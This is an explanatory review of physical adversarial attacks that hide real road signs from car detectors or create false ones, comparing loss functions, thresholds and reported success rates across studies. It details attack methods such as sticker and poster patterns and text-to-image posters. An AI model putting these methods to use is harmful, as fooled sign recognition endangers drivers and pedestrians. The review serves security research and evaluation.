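# Hiding and appearing attacks on traffic sign recognition: goals and measures of success

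## How a car recognises road signs and what the two attacks try to change

Traffic sign recognition (TSR) is a car function that finds road signs, such as speed limits and stop signs, in camera images and reports their type to the driver or the driving software. TSR is common. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States and found direct evidence that 13 of them use a windscreen camera for TSR.

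Since about 2017, security researchers have tried to make sign recognition fail with printed objects, such as stickers on a sign, a poster over it, or a poster where no sign stands. A hiding attack stops the system from detecting a real sign, and an appearing attack makes it detect a sign where there is none. Papers report the success of either attack as a percentage, often in neighbouring columns of one table. The two percentages are not directly comparable, partly because of what the software computes from a single image.

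### From camera frame to dashboard

The central component is a detector, a model that takes a whole image and outputs boxes around objects, each with a class ("stop sign") and a confidence score. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions of the image and then label each region. One-stage detectors such as the YOLO family ("You Only Look Once") do both in a single pass, which makes them faster. Carmakers do not publish which detectors their cars use, so academic studies usually test one or both of these types.

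*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes the steps for YOLO v2. The network divides the image into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and outputs five candidate boxes per cell, or 1,805 per frame, even if the frame shows an empty road. Each box has a position and size, a box confidence (the estimated probability that the box contains any object) and a probability for each of 80 classes. Newer versions output many more boxes. For YOLO v5 with an input of 640 by 640 pixels, the formula in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2022) gives 25,200.

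Nearly all of these boxes are useless, so the software filters them next. It multiplies each box's confidence by the probability of its most likely class and discards the box if the product falls below a confidence threshold. For example, a box with a confidence of 0.6 whose most likely class is "stop sign", with a probability of 0.7, scores 0.42. The software would keep this box at a threshold of 0.25, the value that Jia and colleagues used, but discard it at 0.5.

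Whoever builds the system chooses the threshold, and the choice varies widely. Eykholt and colleagues ran YOLO v2 at 0.1, while their copy of Faster R-CNN had a default of 0.8, although scores from different models do not share a common scale, so the two thresholds cannot be compared directly. For a given model, lowering the threshold makes hiding harder and appearing easier, even if the attacks themselves stay the same.

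A real sign tends to produce several surviving boxes that sit almost on top of one another. A step with the name non-max suppression keeps the highest-scoring box and removes the others that overlap it strongly. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{\mathrm{area}(A \cap B)}{\mathrm{area}(A \cup B)}$$

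Suppose a sign fills a square of 40 by 40 pixels and the detector outputs a box of the same size, 10 pixels too far to the right. The shared area is 30 × 40 = 1,200 pixels and the joint area is 1,600 + 1,600 − 1,200 = 2,000 pixels, so the overlap is 1,200 / 2,000, or 0.6. If the box is 20 pixels too far to the right, the overlap drops to 800 / 2,400, or 0.33.

Researchers also use this number to decide whether a detection is correct. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) explain in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that a common criterion accepts a box only if its overlap with the true box is at least 0.5. In the example, only the first box would count. The criterion is hardest to meet for distant signs, which appear small. If the sign is only 15 pixels wide, the same 10-pixel error leaves an overlap of 0.2.

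A later stage determines which of the remaining detections the driver sees, and when. On the three cars with speed limit recognition that Wang and colleagues tested, the new limit appeared only when the car was halfway past the sign, which makes sense because the limit does not apply before that point. A stop sign has to appear earlier to be useful. Some systems also keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed its position, a design called spatial memorization. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues had instead assumed that a real system would generally follow the majority of its predictions. They acknowledged that they had attacked the detector in isolation and did not know what the rest of a car's control pipeline would do with its output.

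### The output each attack wants

With the threshold in hand, both goals become conditions on the list of boxes. Let $s_b$ be the score of box $b$ for the class "stop sign" (box confidence times class probability) and $\tau$ the threshold. On a single frame, and leaving aside boxes that belong to other objects, the attacker wants

$$\text{hiding: } \max_b s_b < \tau \qquad\qquad \text{appearing: } \max_b s_b \ge \tau$$

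The first condition applies to every box on the sign. If a hiding attack suppresses all but one, the detector still reports a stop sign and the attack fails on that frame. An appearing attack needs only one box above the confidence threshold.

This seems to make appearing attacks easier, but they are also harder in one respect, because the score is the box confidence multiplied by the class probability. *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) points out that the hiding attacker can lower either factor. A box with 0.9 for both has a score of 0.81. If the box confidence falls to 0.25, the score falls to about 0.23, and a detector with a threshold of 0.25 discards the box even though the class probability is still 0.9. The appearing attacker has to raise both factors together, starting from a surface that the detector would normally ignore. The arithmetic of one frame therefore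 does not settle which attack is harder.

A third goal is misclassification, in which the detector still draws its box around the sign but gives it the wrong label. Jia and colleagues distinguish non-target attacks, which are meant to produce any wrong label, from target attacks, which are meant to produce a particular one. Their target attack is meant to make the detector report a 40 km/h sign as 60 km/h. Misclassification gives the driver false information about a real sign, rather than no information, as in a hiding attack.

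Studies differ on whether a misclassified sign counts as hidden. Eykholt and colleagues counted every frame in which the detector reported no stop sign as a success, including frames in which it boxed the sign but gave it another label. Jia and colleagues required the best score over all classes to fall below 0.25, so that a mislabelled sign would not count as hidden. They also required the unaltered sign to score above 0.25, to exclude signs that the detector would have missed without the attack.

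The names vary from paper to paper. Eykholt and colleagues introduced "disappearance attack" and "creation attack". Zhao and colleagues used "hiding attack" and "appearing attack" for what they described as two existing types, and much of the later work on road signs uses these names. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) uses a third set: object-vanishing, object-fabrication and object-mislabeling. These terms correspond only loosely to the others, because object-vanishing in that paper means that the detector loses every object in the image, not just one chosen sign. Some authors also call the appearing attack an "appearance attack", where "appearance" refers to an object appearing, not to how it looks.

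Definitions of an appearing attack differ on whether people may take the object for a real sign. Wang and colleagues require only that the system make a false detection at a place the attacker chooses, so a good copy of a stop sign on a pole would qualify. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, add the condition that people must not take the object for a traffic sign, which makes a high success rate harder to achieve. They rule out an earlier method's patterns as appearing attacks because 68% of the participants in their user study recognised those patterns as ordinary signs.

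### Why a classifier cannot lose a sign

Many of the early experiments used a classifier rather than a detector. A classifier receives an image already cropped to a sign and assigns it one class from a fixed list. Its class probabilities add up to one. With a list of three signs, an unaltered stop sign might get 0.90 for "stop", 0.06 for "yield" and 0.04 for "limit 40". An attack can change these to 0.10, 0.75 and 0.15, which makes the output "yield". No combination of the three probabilities means "there is no sign here", so the model would return one of the three signs even for a photograph of a hedge.

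An attack on such a classifier can therefore only cause misclassification. Hiding in the strict sense requires a detector, whose boxes can all score below the threshold, or a classifier that can reject an input, for example through a "background" class or a minimum score.

This distinction caused a dispute in 2017. Ivan Evtimov and colleagues had altered stop signs with posters and stickers so that two classifiers misclassified them from many positions. One classifier could recognise 17 kinds of US sign, and both worked on crops of 32 by 32 pixels. Lu and colleagues ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the images and videos from that study. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones.

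They offered several explanations. Cropping tightly and resizing to a standard format removes most of the effect of distance and viewing angle, so the attack did not have to work across different distances and angles. A detector places its boxes imprecisely, so the pattern appears in a slightly different position inside the box each time. A detector such as YOLO also uses pixels outside the box. These explanations are plausible, but Lu and colleagues offered them partly as speculation and did not test them one by one. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), published two months later, gives the same explanation, that cropping is a poor substitute for the way a detector selects its boxes.

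Lu and colleagues also concluded that there was no evidence that any physical pattern could fool a detector. That conclusion no longer holds, because Wang and colleagues have since compiled a list of successful physical hiding attacks, the earliest of which is in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. But it remains true that a high misclassification rate on cropped signs is not evidence that anyone can hide a sign from a detector.

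### Distance, angle and light

The image of a sticker changes as the car drives towards it. Between 25 metres and 5 metres, the sign becomes five times as wide in the frame and drifts towards the edge, so different grid cells process it. In their first attempts, Eykholt and colleagues noticed that a pattern stopped working when the object merely moved to another place in the picture. Sun, cloud and headlights also change the colours, and from far away the camera may not resolve the details of the pattern.

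An attack's range also matters for safety. Zhao and colleagues cite a braking distance of 20 metres for a car travelling at 60 km/h on a dry road. The earlier attacks on detectors that they compared with their own worked only up to 9 or 12 metres.

The standard answer is expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced. The older approach searched for an altered image that produces the wrong output in one fixed view. Athalye and colleagues instead choose a range of views $T$ (rotations, sizes, lighting, camera noise), draw random samples $t$ from it, and look for the altered image $x'$ that does best on average:

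$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y \mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d(t(x'), t(x))\big]$$

The first term rewards a high probability for the attacker's target class $y$. The second penalises looking different from the original $x$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. Jia and colleagues drop the penalty for appearing attacks on signs, because there is no original sign for the object to resemble.

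Athalye and colleagues tested the method on a classifier by altering 1,000 images and trying each under 1,000 random transformations. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen class 96.4% of the time. The method worked less well on physical objects. The classifier labelled a 3D-printed turtle "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs, and a baseball "espresso" in 59 of 100. The wider the range of views the attack must cover, the more the designer generally has to alter the object. Before this work, some researchers had concluded that physical attacks were not feasible and posed no threat, according to *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019).

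The usefulness of an average over simulated views depends on how realistic the simulation is. Jia and colleagues added blur and low resolution to imitate a camera in a moving car. Zhao and colleagues argued that random distortions were not enough, because detectors also respond to a sign's surroundings. For example, a stop sign on a pole beside a road is easier to detect than the same sign against an odd background.

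An average can also conceal failures at particular distances. A pattern that works at 19 of 20 distances and fails completely at the twentieth has an average of 95%. That one failure hardly matters for an appearing attack, but a hiding attack may fail if the car detects the sign at that distance and then remembers it.

### What the attacker knows

The designer needs access to a model's internals to run this kind of search on it directly. The attack taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. NIST calls this a very strong assumption and justifies it as a test against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to send it inputs and observe its outputs.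 In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters.

Commercial sign recognition is a black box to outsiders, and Wang and colleagues know of no general way to reverse-engineer it. Researchers who want to test a real car therefore rely on transfer. They design the pattern using a substitute model they can inspect, such as YOLO v5, and then place the finished object in front of the car, hoping that both models make the same mistake.

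One paper can contain both white-box and black-box results, so a success rate means little unless the reader knows which setting it comes from. Zhao and colleagues worked mainly white-box and added preliminary transfer tests on other academic models. Jia and colleagues describe their target as a black box, which was true of the car, but they designed their patterns on YOLO v5 and measured most of their results on that model. Ma and colleagues began with a white-box design and then tested it on two commercial systems.

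A failed transfer is harder to interpret than a failed white-box attack. If the car still displays the stop sign, the driver can't tell whether the pattern failed completely against the car's detector or worked on most frames, with later stages recovering the sign from the rest.

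## Hiding attacks: keeping a real sign from being detected

A detector reports a sign if even one box on it scores above the threshold, so a hiding attack has to lower the highest score, and a pattern that lowers the average may not do that. Suppose three boxes cover a stop sign and the threshold is 0.25. One pattern lowers their scores to 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45, while another lowers all three to 0.20. The first pattern gives the lower average (0.18), but the detector still reports the sign because of the third box, whereas the second pattern hides it.

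### The disappearance loss

Eykholt and colleagues turned this goal into a loss, a number that the search for a pattern tries to make as small as possible. For YOLO v2, their disappearance loss is

$$J_d(x,y)=\max_{k,\,b}\; P_{k,b}(y\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is an image that contains the altered sign and $y$ is the class to suppress ("stop sign"). The network assigns probability $P_{k,b}(y\mid x)$ to class $y$ for box $b$ in grid cell $k$. The maximum covers all 1,805 boxes in the frame because the sign can appear in any cell.

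The loss leaves out the box confidence. Since that factor cannot exceed one, every score is below the threshold once the largest $P$ is.

The search then minimises the average loss over many images, together with two penalties:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\lambda\, TV(M_x\cdot\delta)+NPS(M_x\cdot\delta)+\mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\,J_d\big(x_i+T_i(M_x\cdot\delta),\,y\big)$$

The pattern is $\delta$, and the mask $M_x$ confines it to a chosen part of the sign. $T_i$ moves and rotates the pattern to match the sign in image $x_i$ from the collection $X^V$. The total variation $TV$ adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it favours smooth patterns, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Eykholt and colleagues added the $TV$ term because pixelated patterns lost their effect at a distance. $NPS$, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

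The search takes the maximum within each image, then averages these maxima over the images. A pattern can therefore get a good value even if one box remains in a few views, as long as it hides the sign well in the others.

Two-stage detectors pose the same problem in another form, because several region proposals of different sizes and shapes can cover one sign. *ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) attacked Faster R-CNN by averaging a loss over all the proposals. Two of its three attacks aimed to make the detector label a stop sign as "person" or "sports ball". The more conspicuous version of the "person" pattern succeeded in 87% of the indoor test photographs. Whether a sign mislabelled in this way counts as hidden depends on how the evaluation defines a successful hiding attack.

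### The 2017 dispute over physical stop signs

A year earlier, researchers still disagreed about whether any printed pattern could hide a stop sign from a detector. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues used three existing methods to alter 100 cropped photographs of stop signs so that YOLO would miss them. They printed the altered images on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which they considered equivalent to a full-size sign a few metres away.

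The method that worked best at close range reduced YOLO's detection rate at 0.5 metres from 65% for unaltered prints to 29% for altered ones. At 1.5 metres the rates were nearly equal, at 28% for unaltered prints and 27% for altered ones. Lu and colleagues concluded that changes in distance destroy the effect, so an approaching car would classify most frames correctly.

This was weak evidence against hiding attacks in general. YOLO missed most of the unaltered prints at 1.5 metres, so the comparison there depends on fewer than 30 detections on each side, and none of the three methods searched for a pattern that works at several distances. The researchers had designed some prints against a sign classifier, and these even had a larger effect on YOLO from further away. It detected 47% of them at 0.5 metres, compared with 67% of unaltered prints, but only 7% at 1.5 metres, compared with 30% of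 unaltered prints. Lu and colleagues attributed this to the coarser patterns on these prints, which remain visible from further away. They left open whether someone could design a pattern that works in most viewing conditions.

In their October paper, which showed that stop signs designed to fool classifiers did not fool detectors, Lu and colleagues also doubted on theoretical grounds that a pattern could work from many positions. Such a pattern has to cause errors over a continuous range of distances and angles, and they asked how a network's errors could be so neatly organised. They did not rule out such a pattern, but they considered one that works only occasionally, from the right viewpoint, more likely.

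Two replies appeared in December. One, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, came from three of the same four researchers, who had now built a stop sign that fooled a detector. They made three patterns, all of which worked when inserted digitally into video. They then printed the patterns, stuck them on a real sign and filmed it from a passing car. Faster R-CNN detected the sign with the first pattern in 121 of 185 frames (65%), and an ordinary sign nearby in 109 of 187 (58%). Only the third and most extreme pattern made a clear difference, with detections in 78 of 209 frames (37%), compared with 151 of 205 (74%) for the ordinary sign. The ordinary sign was smaller, 20 inches wide instead of 30, so the comparison may understate the effect.

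The same researchers found that patterns covering only part of the sign worked only occasionally. The other reply, *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017), claimed success with this kind of pattern. Eykholt's team put two rectangular stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it. YOLO v2, at its default threshold of 0.25, detected the sign only when the camera was close. A blog post by members of the same group, *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017), put this distance at about 3 to 4 feet (roughly one metre).

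Neither text gave a success rate or the full algorithm. Chen and colleagues objected that the only evidence was an indoor video shot at short distance. The criticism was fair at the time, and the group answered most of it in a longer 2018 paper.

### Posters and stickers against YOLO v2

The 2018 paper has two versions of the attack. One covers the stop sign with a full-size poster, and the other covers parts of it with two stickers. Eykholt and colleagues designed both with full access to YOLO v2. For each test, they recorded several seconds of video, starting 30 feet (9 metres) from the sign and stopping when the sign was out of the picture. To test transfer, they also ran the videos through Faster R-CNN, which they had not used in the design. The table gives the number of frames in which each detector found no stop sign.

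| Version and place | YOLO v2 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Poster, indoors | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 189 of 220 (85.9%) |
| Poster, outdoors | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 84 of 209 (40.2%) |
| Stickers, indoors | 210 of 247 (85.0%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) |
| Stickers, outdoors | 146 of 230 (63.5%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

The YOLO v2 results are good evidence that a printed object can hide a sign from a detector for most of a short approach. The low threshold of 0.1 made the attacker's task harder.

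The transfer results are harder to interpret. The poster did about equally well against both detectors indoors, but Faster R-CNN ran at a threshold of 0.8, so it would have discarded a stop sign that it scored at 0.7. The tables also contain no matching counts for an unaltered sign, so Faster R-CNN might also have missed an unaltered sign in some of the 47 outdoor frames where it missed the stickered one.

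The stickers did especially badly at the end of the approach, when part of the sign had left the picture and YOLO v2 detected a stop sign very frequently. The poster did not have this problem, probably because some of its pattern was always in view. Poor light, sharp angles and long distances also caused trouble, because the camera then recorded only the sign's shape, general colour and lettering, and not the details of the pattern.

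Nine metres is also less than half the braking distance at 60 km/h. A detector that recognised the sign at 25 metres would have alerted the car before losing the sign at 9.

### Longer distances and realistic backgrounds

Zhao and colleagues extended the range to 25 metres with two additions to the search. The first, feature-interference reinforcement, adds a term to the loss:

$$\alpha\, C^{box}+\beta\, p(\text{stop sign})+c\,\Big(\sum |v-v'|^2\Big)^{-1}$$

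The first two terms lower the box confidence and the class probability. The third concerns the hidden layers, which lie between the image and the final boxes. The vector $v$ summarises how these layers respond to an ordinary sign, and $v'$ how they respond to the altered sign in an otherwise identical image. The third term shrinks as the two vectors move further apart. The idea is that a pattern that disrupts the sign's features early leaves the later layers with less to recognise, so its success should depend less on the exact view.

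The second addition, enhanced realistic constraints generation, runs the search on images of street scenes instead of random backgrounds, with the altered sign placed at a plausible position, size and angle. Detectors find signs more easily in such scenes, so weak patterns fail during the search and the program can improve them.

The surroundings had a large effect. With the sign on a pole, YOLO v3 missed it in 92.4% of frames indoors but only 53% outdoors. When Zhao and colleagues removed the pole, the outdoor rate rose to 76.6%. A laboratory test of a sign without its pole can therefore make a hiding attack look much stronger than it is at the roadside.

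To measure what each addition contributed, Zhao and colleagues filmed the sign from straight ahead at 5 to 25 metres. Realistic backgrounds raised the average success rate against YOLO v3 from 31% to 53%, and adding feature interference raised it to 60%. Against Faster R-CNN, realistic backgrounds raised the rate from 43% to 67%. Most of the gain against YOLO v3 came from the backgrounds, although the experiment did not test feature interference without them.

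Success also varied with distance and angle. Averaged over all angles, the attack on YOLO v3 worked in 89% of frames at 20 to 25 metres and 70% at 10 to 15 metres. Averaged over distance, it worked in 83% of frames at an angle of 60 degrees and 60% from straight ahead.

Unlike Eykholt and colleagues, they also reported how often the detector found the unaltered sign. At 20 to 25 metres, YOLO v3 found it in 72% to 93% of frames, depending on the angle, with an average of about 85%. Around 15 percentage points of the 89% could therefore be ordinary misses. Within 10 metres, YOLO v3 found the unaltered sign in every frame, so any success at that range is due to the pattern.

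The attack was weakest when the camera faced the sign nearly head-on, as it does for most of the approach on a straight road. It also weakened as the camera came closer. Zhao and colleagues argue that a detection within 10 metres may come too late for the car to stop. That is true at 60 km/h, but braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 30 km/h needs only about 5 metres once the brakes are on. They ran their driving tests at 6 and 30 km/h, using a phone as the camera. At 30 km/h, the detector missed the sign in 72% of frames on a straight road and 60% at a crossroads. A car at that speed might still have had time to stop after a late detection.

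### Other models and later tests

The results for YOLO v3 come from patterns designed on YOLO v3. When Zhao and colleagues ran their outdoor videos through other detectors, success depended heavily on which model they had used to design the pattern. Patterns designed on Faster R-CNN hid the sign in 58% to 78% of frames, while those designed on YOLO v3 mostly hid it in fewer than 20%. The detector under attack also matters. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Mask R-CNN, another two-stage detector, is very sensitive to stop signs, which makes a real one harder to hide.

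Results on commercial systems are similarly uneven. Wang and colleagues found that published attacks could succeed every time against a particular function of a particular system, but did not do so against commercial systems in general.

A pattern that hides a sign from one model can fail against a second model that receives images from the same camera. In a road test reported in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a car approached a printed stop sign made with the ShapeShifter method, starting 50 metres away. The object detector missed the sign at 25 and 20 metres. An instance segmentation model, which marks the exact pixels that belong to each object, found it at both distances. The researchers used this disagreement as a warning of an attack. They had optimised the pattern only against the detector, so the test does not show whether one printed sign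 could fool both models.

### People must still recognise the sign

A test of a hiding attack needs to check both that the detector misses the altered sign and that people can still recognise it under the same viewing conditions. Throwing a blanket over a stop sign would hide it from the detector, but drivers would miss it too, and the test would reveal nothing about the detector's weaknesses.

Chen and colleagues wanted people to still recognise the altered sign. They first tried to keep it similar to a real one by penalising the squared differences between their pixels. However, the pattern survived printing and changes of view only when the penalty was so weak that people had difficulty recognising the sign. They then changed only the red part of the sign and left the white word "STOP" intact. This preserved the contrast between the letters and the background, so they could use stronger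 patterns while keeping the sign legible.

They also criticised the sign from *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, which they considered hard even for people to see because it contrasted poorly with its surroundings. The paper's detection counts partly support this criticism. Across all distances and both brightness versions of the most extreme pattern, Faster R-CNN detected the altered sign in only 13 of 77 frames in front of trees, compared with 71 of 77 for the ordinary sign. Against the sky, where the contrast was high, it detected the altered sign in 65 of 132 frames and the ordinary one in 80 of 128. Most of the effect appeared in front of trees, and *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* mentions poor contrast as a possible explanation. The trees alone did not hide the ordinary sign, but a pattern that blends into foliage is close to camouflage and may hide the sign from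 drivers too.

A stop sign with bright stickers can be legible and still look odd enough for someone to report it. Eykholt and colleagues accepted visible patterns but wanted them to resemble graffiti or lighting effects. Zhao and colleagues covered 20% to 25% of the sign and tried several styles, including a reddish one meant to blend in with the sign's own colour. That style hid the sign from YOLO v3 in only about 30% of outdoor frames, compared with more than 50% for the other styles. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) describes the same conflict in patch attacks generally, where choosing a patch's content, shape, size and position for the greatest effect tends to make it conspicuous. Some newer attacks therefore imitate things people expect to see on a sign, such as rust, snow or shadows.

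Neither Eykholt and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues report testing whether people could still read the altered signs. The stickers leave most of the sign uncovered, so people could probably still read it up close. This is less certain at 25 metres or in poor light. A direct test would be to show people the same video frames as the detector and count an attack as successful only when people recognise the stop sign and the detector does not.

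## Appearing attacks: producing a sign detection where no sign stands

An appearing attack needs only one box above the confidence threshold, but that box has to be at the attack object. If the object covers the area $O$ in the image, the attacker needs a box $b$ with

$$s_b \ge \tau \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{IoU}(b,O) \ge \rho$$

The score $s_b$ and the threshold $\tau$ are as before, and $\rho$ is the minimum overlap required, for example 0.5. The overlap condition excludes frames in which the detector reports a stop sign somewhere else, such as a real one across the junction. Researchers can usually omit this condition if the scene has no real signs.

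The disappearance loss lowers the highest score anywhere in the frame, whereas an appearing attack raises one score at a place the designer chooses. YOLO v3, for example, detects objects at three scales (small, medium and large) and reports an object detected at any of them. A hiding attack therefore has to keep the sign below the threshold at all three. Zhao and colleagues aimed their appearing attack at the small-object scale alone, because it works with fewer pixels and they considered it the easiest to attack.

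### The 2018 creation experiment

Eykholt and colleagues gave their attack a creation loss, which the search tries to make as large as possible:

$$J_c(x,y)=o+(1-o)\cdot P_{k,b}(y\mid x)$$

The value $o$ is 1 if the confidence of box $b$ in grid cell $k$ exceeds 0.2, and 0 otherwise. $P_{k,b}(y\mid x)$ is again the probability of the class "stop sign" for that box. They describe the search as first raising the box confidence to 0.2, then raising only the class probability. Their detector kept boxes that scored at least 0.1, so a box with a confidence of 0.2 needs a class probability of at least 50% to be kept.

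The printed formula does not quite match this description. It equals 1 as soon as the box confidence passes 0.2, whatever the class probability, so there would be no reason to continue the search. The description in words is probably closer to the method actually used.

Eykholt and colleagues stuck several copies of one sticker on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed them from within 10 feet (3 metres). YOLO v2 detected stop signs in 25% to 79% of the frames, depending on the video. The researchers called these results preliminary. They had spent much less time on this attack than on the hiding attack, and found it more sensitive to the sticker's size, its surroundings and the movement of the camera.

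The percentages are hard to interpret because a frame can contain several copies of the sticker. One sample frame shows four, and a single detection is enough for the frame to count as containing a stop sign. If each of four stickers worked in 25% of frames, independently of the others, at least one would work in $1-0.75^4$, or 68%, of frames. Stickers on the same wall are unlikely to be independent, but the rate for one sticker could still be well below the published range. The low threshold also raised the percentages.

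### Altered logos and blank signs

*Rogue Signs* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack called sign embedding, which alters a round logo so that a recognition system labels it as a traffic sign. The test system was simpler than YOLO. A shape detector searched each frame for circles, and a classifier trained on 43 types of German sign then labelled each 32×32-pixel crop. The system discarded crops that the classifier labelled with low confidence. A round logo passes the shape detector unaltered, so the attacker only has to make the classifier confident of the chosen class.

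The researchers tried two versions. The logo attack changes a familiar logo as little as possible. The custom sign attack starts from a blank coloured disc and searches for colours to fill a fixed outline, such as the words "Hello, World". They printed two examples of each, 30 inches (76 cm) wide, and drove towards them at about 10 mph (16 km/h) from 80 feet (24 metres) away. The classifier gave the attacker's label in 56.60% of the frames in which a sign was detected for the logos, and 95.24% for the custom signs.

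"Detected frames" are those in which the shape detector found the circle. The percentages exclude frames in which it found nothing, even though those are failures for the attacker. Elsewhere in the paper, Sitawarin and colleagues define success as a share of all frames, and by that definition the rates could be lower.

The longer paper by Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018), *DARTS*, reports digital tests in which custom signs did worse than logos, the reverse of the road result. Under random changes of brightness, angle and size, the classifier gave the attacker's label to 65% of the logo images but only 19% of the custom sign images. The road test covered only two examples of each kind, and Sitawarin and colleagues describe selecting examples as part of their procedure. The road results probably show how well a carefully chosen example can perform and are weak evidence about a typical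 one.

### A pattern with a near part and a far part

A poster that spans 20 pixels at 25 metres spans 100 at 5 metres, and one pattern has to work at both sizes. Up close, the poster's centre takes up about as much of the image as the whole poster does from far away. Zhao and colleagues therefore adjusted the entire pattern when the simulated poster was small in the frame, and only the centre when the poster was large. They call the result a nested adversarial example because it has a near pattern inside a far pattern.

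For each simulated view, the program works out which grid cell $N$ contains the centre of the poster and minimises

$$1-C^{box}_{N}+\beta\sum_j |p_{N,j}-y_j|^2$$

The first term, $1-C^{box}_N$, shrinks as the box confidence rises. The sum compares the probability $p_{N,j}$ of each class $j$ with a target $y_j$, which is 1 for "stop sign" and 0 for everything else. $\beta$ sets the weight of the sum. The search therefore raises both factors of the score together, whereas Eykholt and colleagues describe raising one and then the other.

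Zhao and colleagues printed the pattern as a 60 by 60 cm poster and filmed it outdoors. On a cloudy day, YOLO v3 reported a stop sign in more than 98% of frames at 5 to 10 metres, at every angle up to 60 degrees. From straight ahead, the rate stayed above 80% out to 25 metres. On a sunny day, the rate fell quickly beyond 15 metres, which they attribute to reflections. In driving tests, the attack worked in 63% to 81% of frames.

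The appearing attack was strongest close up and from straight ahead, where the same team's hiding attack was weakest. At short range, the camera records more of both the pattern and a real sign. Zhao and colleagues argue that a false stop sign at 10 metres is still dangerous because the car may brake at once.

The experiments did not compare the nested pattern with an ordinary one of the same size, so they do not show how much the nesting contributed. Wang and colleagues later recalculated its benefit for systems that keep detected signs in memory.

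Appearing and hiding attacks also transferred differently to other detectors. In outdoor tests of attacks designed on YOLO v3, the poster made Mask R-CNN detect a stop sign in 56% of frames, while the hiding pattern worked on Mask R-CNN in only 9%. Mask R-CNN's suspected sensitivity to stop signs would explain both results, since it would make a real sign harder to hide and a false one easier to produce. It would not explain why the poster worked in only 8% of outdoor frames on SSD, which is a one-stage detector like YOLO v3.

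Ma and colleagues later found much weaker transfer for the same attack. They pasted Zhao and colleagues' pattern into photographs 1,000 times, at random sizes and angles, and ran eight detectors on the results. YOLO v3 detected a stop sign in 98.6% of cases, but Mask R-CNN did so in only 6.7%, and the average over all eight was 17.0%. The pasted copies were digital and at most 150 pixels wide, while Zhao and colleagues had filmed a real poster. In both tests, the pattern worked best on the model it was designed for.

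### Images from text-to-image models

In *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*, Sato, Yue and colleagues (2024) used text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions, without using a detector to guide the generation. They asked for a stop sign but changed the description so that the picture would lack features people rely on to recognise one, for example by asking for a square sign. Removing shape, colour, text and pattern, singly or in combination, gives 15 kinds of description. They found that detectors often still reported the object when these features had been removed.

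Sato and colleagues reported that generated images could reach a detection rate of 88% while remaining stealthy to 93% of the people in a user study. They also printed some of the images and tried them on a production car. The attack is black-box because it needs no access to any detector. It gives the attacker little control, because the only way to improve a failed image is to generate another.

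In *MAGIC*, Xing, Chung and colleagues (2024) retested the published images with YOLO v5, placing each one first on a plain black background and then, at the same size and position, in a photograph of a street. The detector generally reported fewer stop signs in the street scene. One image scored 0.80 in one street and went undetected in another. Large images scored about the same wherever they were placed in the frame, but the scores of small ones depended heavily on position. A detection rate for isolated images can therefore overstate what an attacker would achieve at the roadside, especially at a distance. Xing and colleagues were introducing a rival method that takes the scene into account, and their test was digital, but the comparison is simple and uses the original images.

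DiffSign, the method of Ma and colleagues, combines a text-to-image model with a search against YOLO v5. The program generates an image, places it in a street scene, runs the detector, and adjusts the random noise from which the image model starts. It repeats this to reduce the sum of two losses. The detection loss is

$$L_d=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{b}\big(\max(0,\;\tau-s_b)\big)^2$$

The sum covers the $k$ boxes that overlap the object most. A box above the threshold adds nothing. With a threshold of 0.25, three boxes with scores of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.40 fall short by 0.20, 0.10 and 0, so the loss is (0.04 + 0.01 + 0) / 3, or about 0.017. The detector already reports a sign because of the box at 0.40, but the search continues until the other two pass the threshold too. This is more than the goal requires, but it may give the attack a margin when the view changes.

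Without the restriction to overlapping boxes, the search produced many detections in the background, and success for stop signs in digital tests dropped from 82% to 19%.

The other loss, the similarity loss, keeps the image from looking like a sign to people. It uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, to compare the image with only the unusual part of the description, such as "with a ghost paint on it". When Ma and colleagues removed this loss, the success rate for stop signs rose slightly, to 89%, but the images often contained the word "STOP".

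For the outdoor tests they printed posters of 60 by 60 cm and filmed them at distances up to 30 metres.

| Light | False stop sign | False 5 km/h limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 85.4% | 97.7% |
| Cloudy | 74.7% | 98.8% |
| Night | 47.8% | 96.6% |

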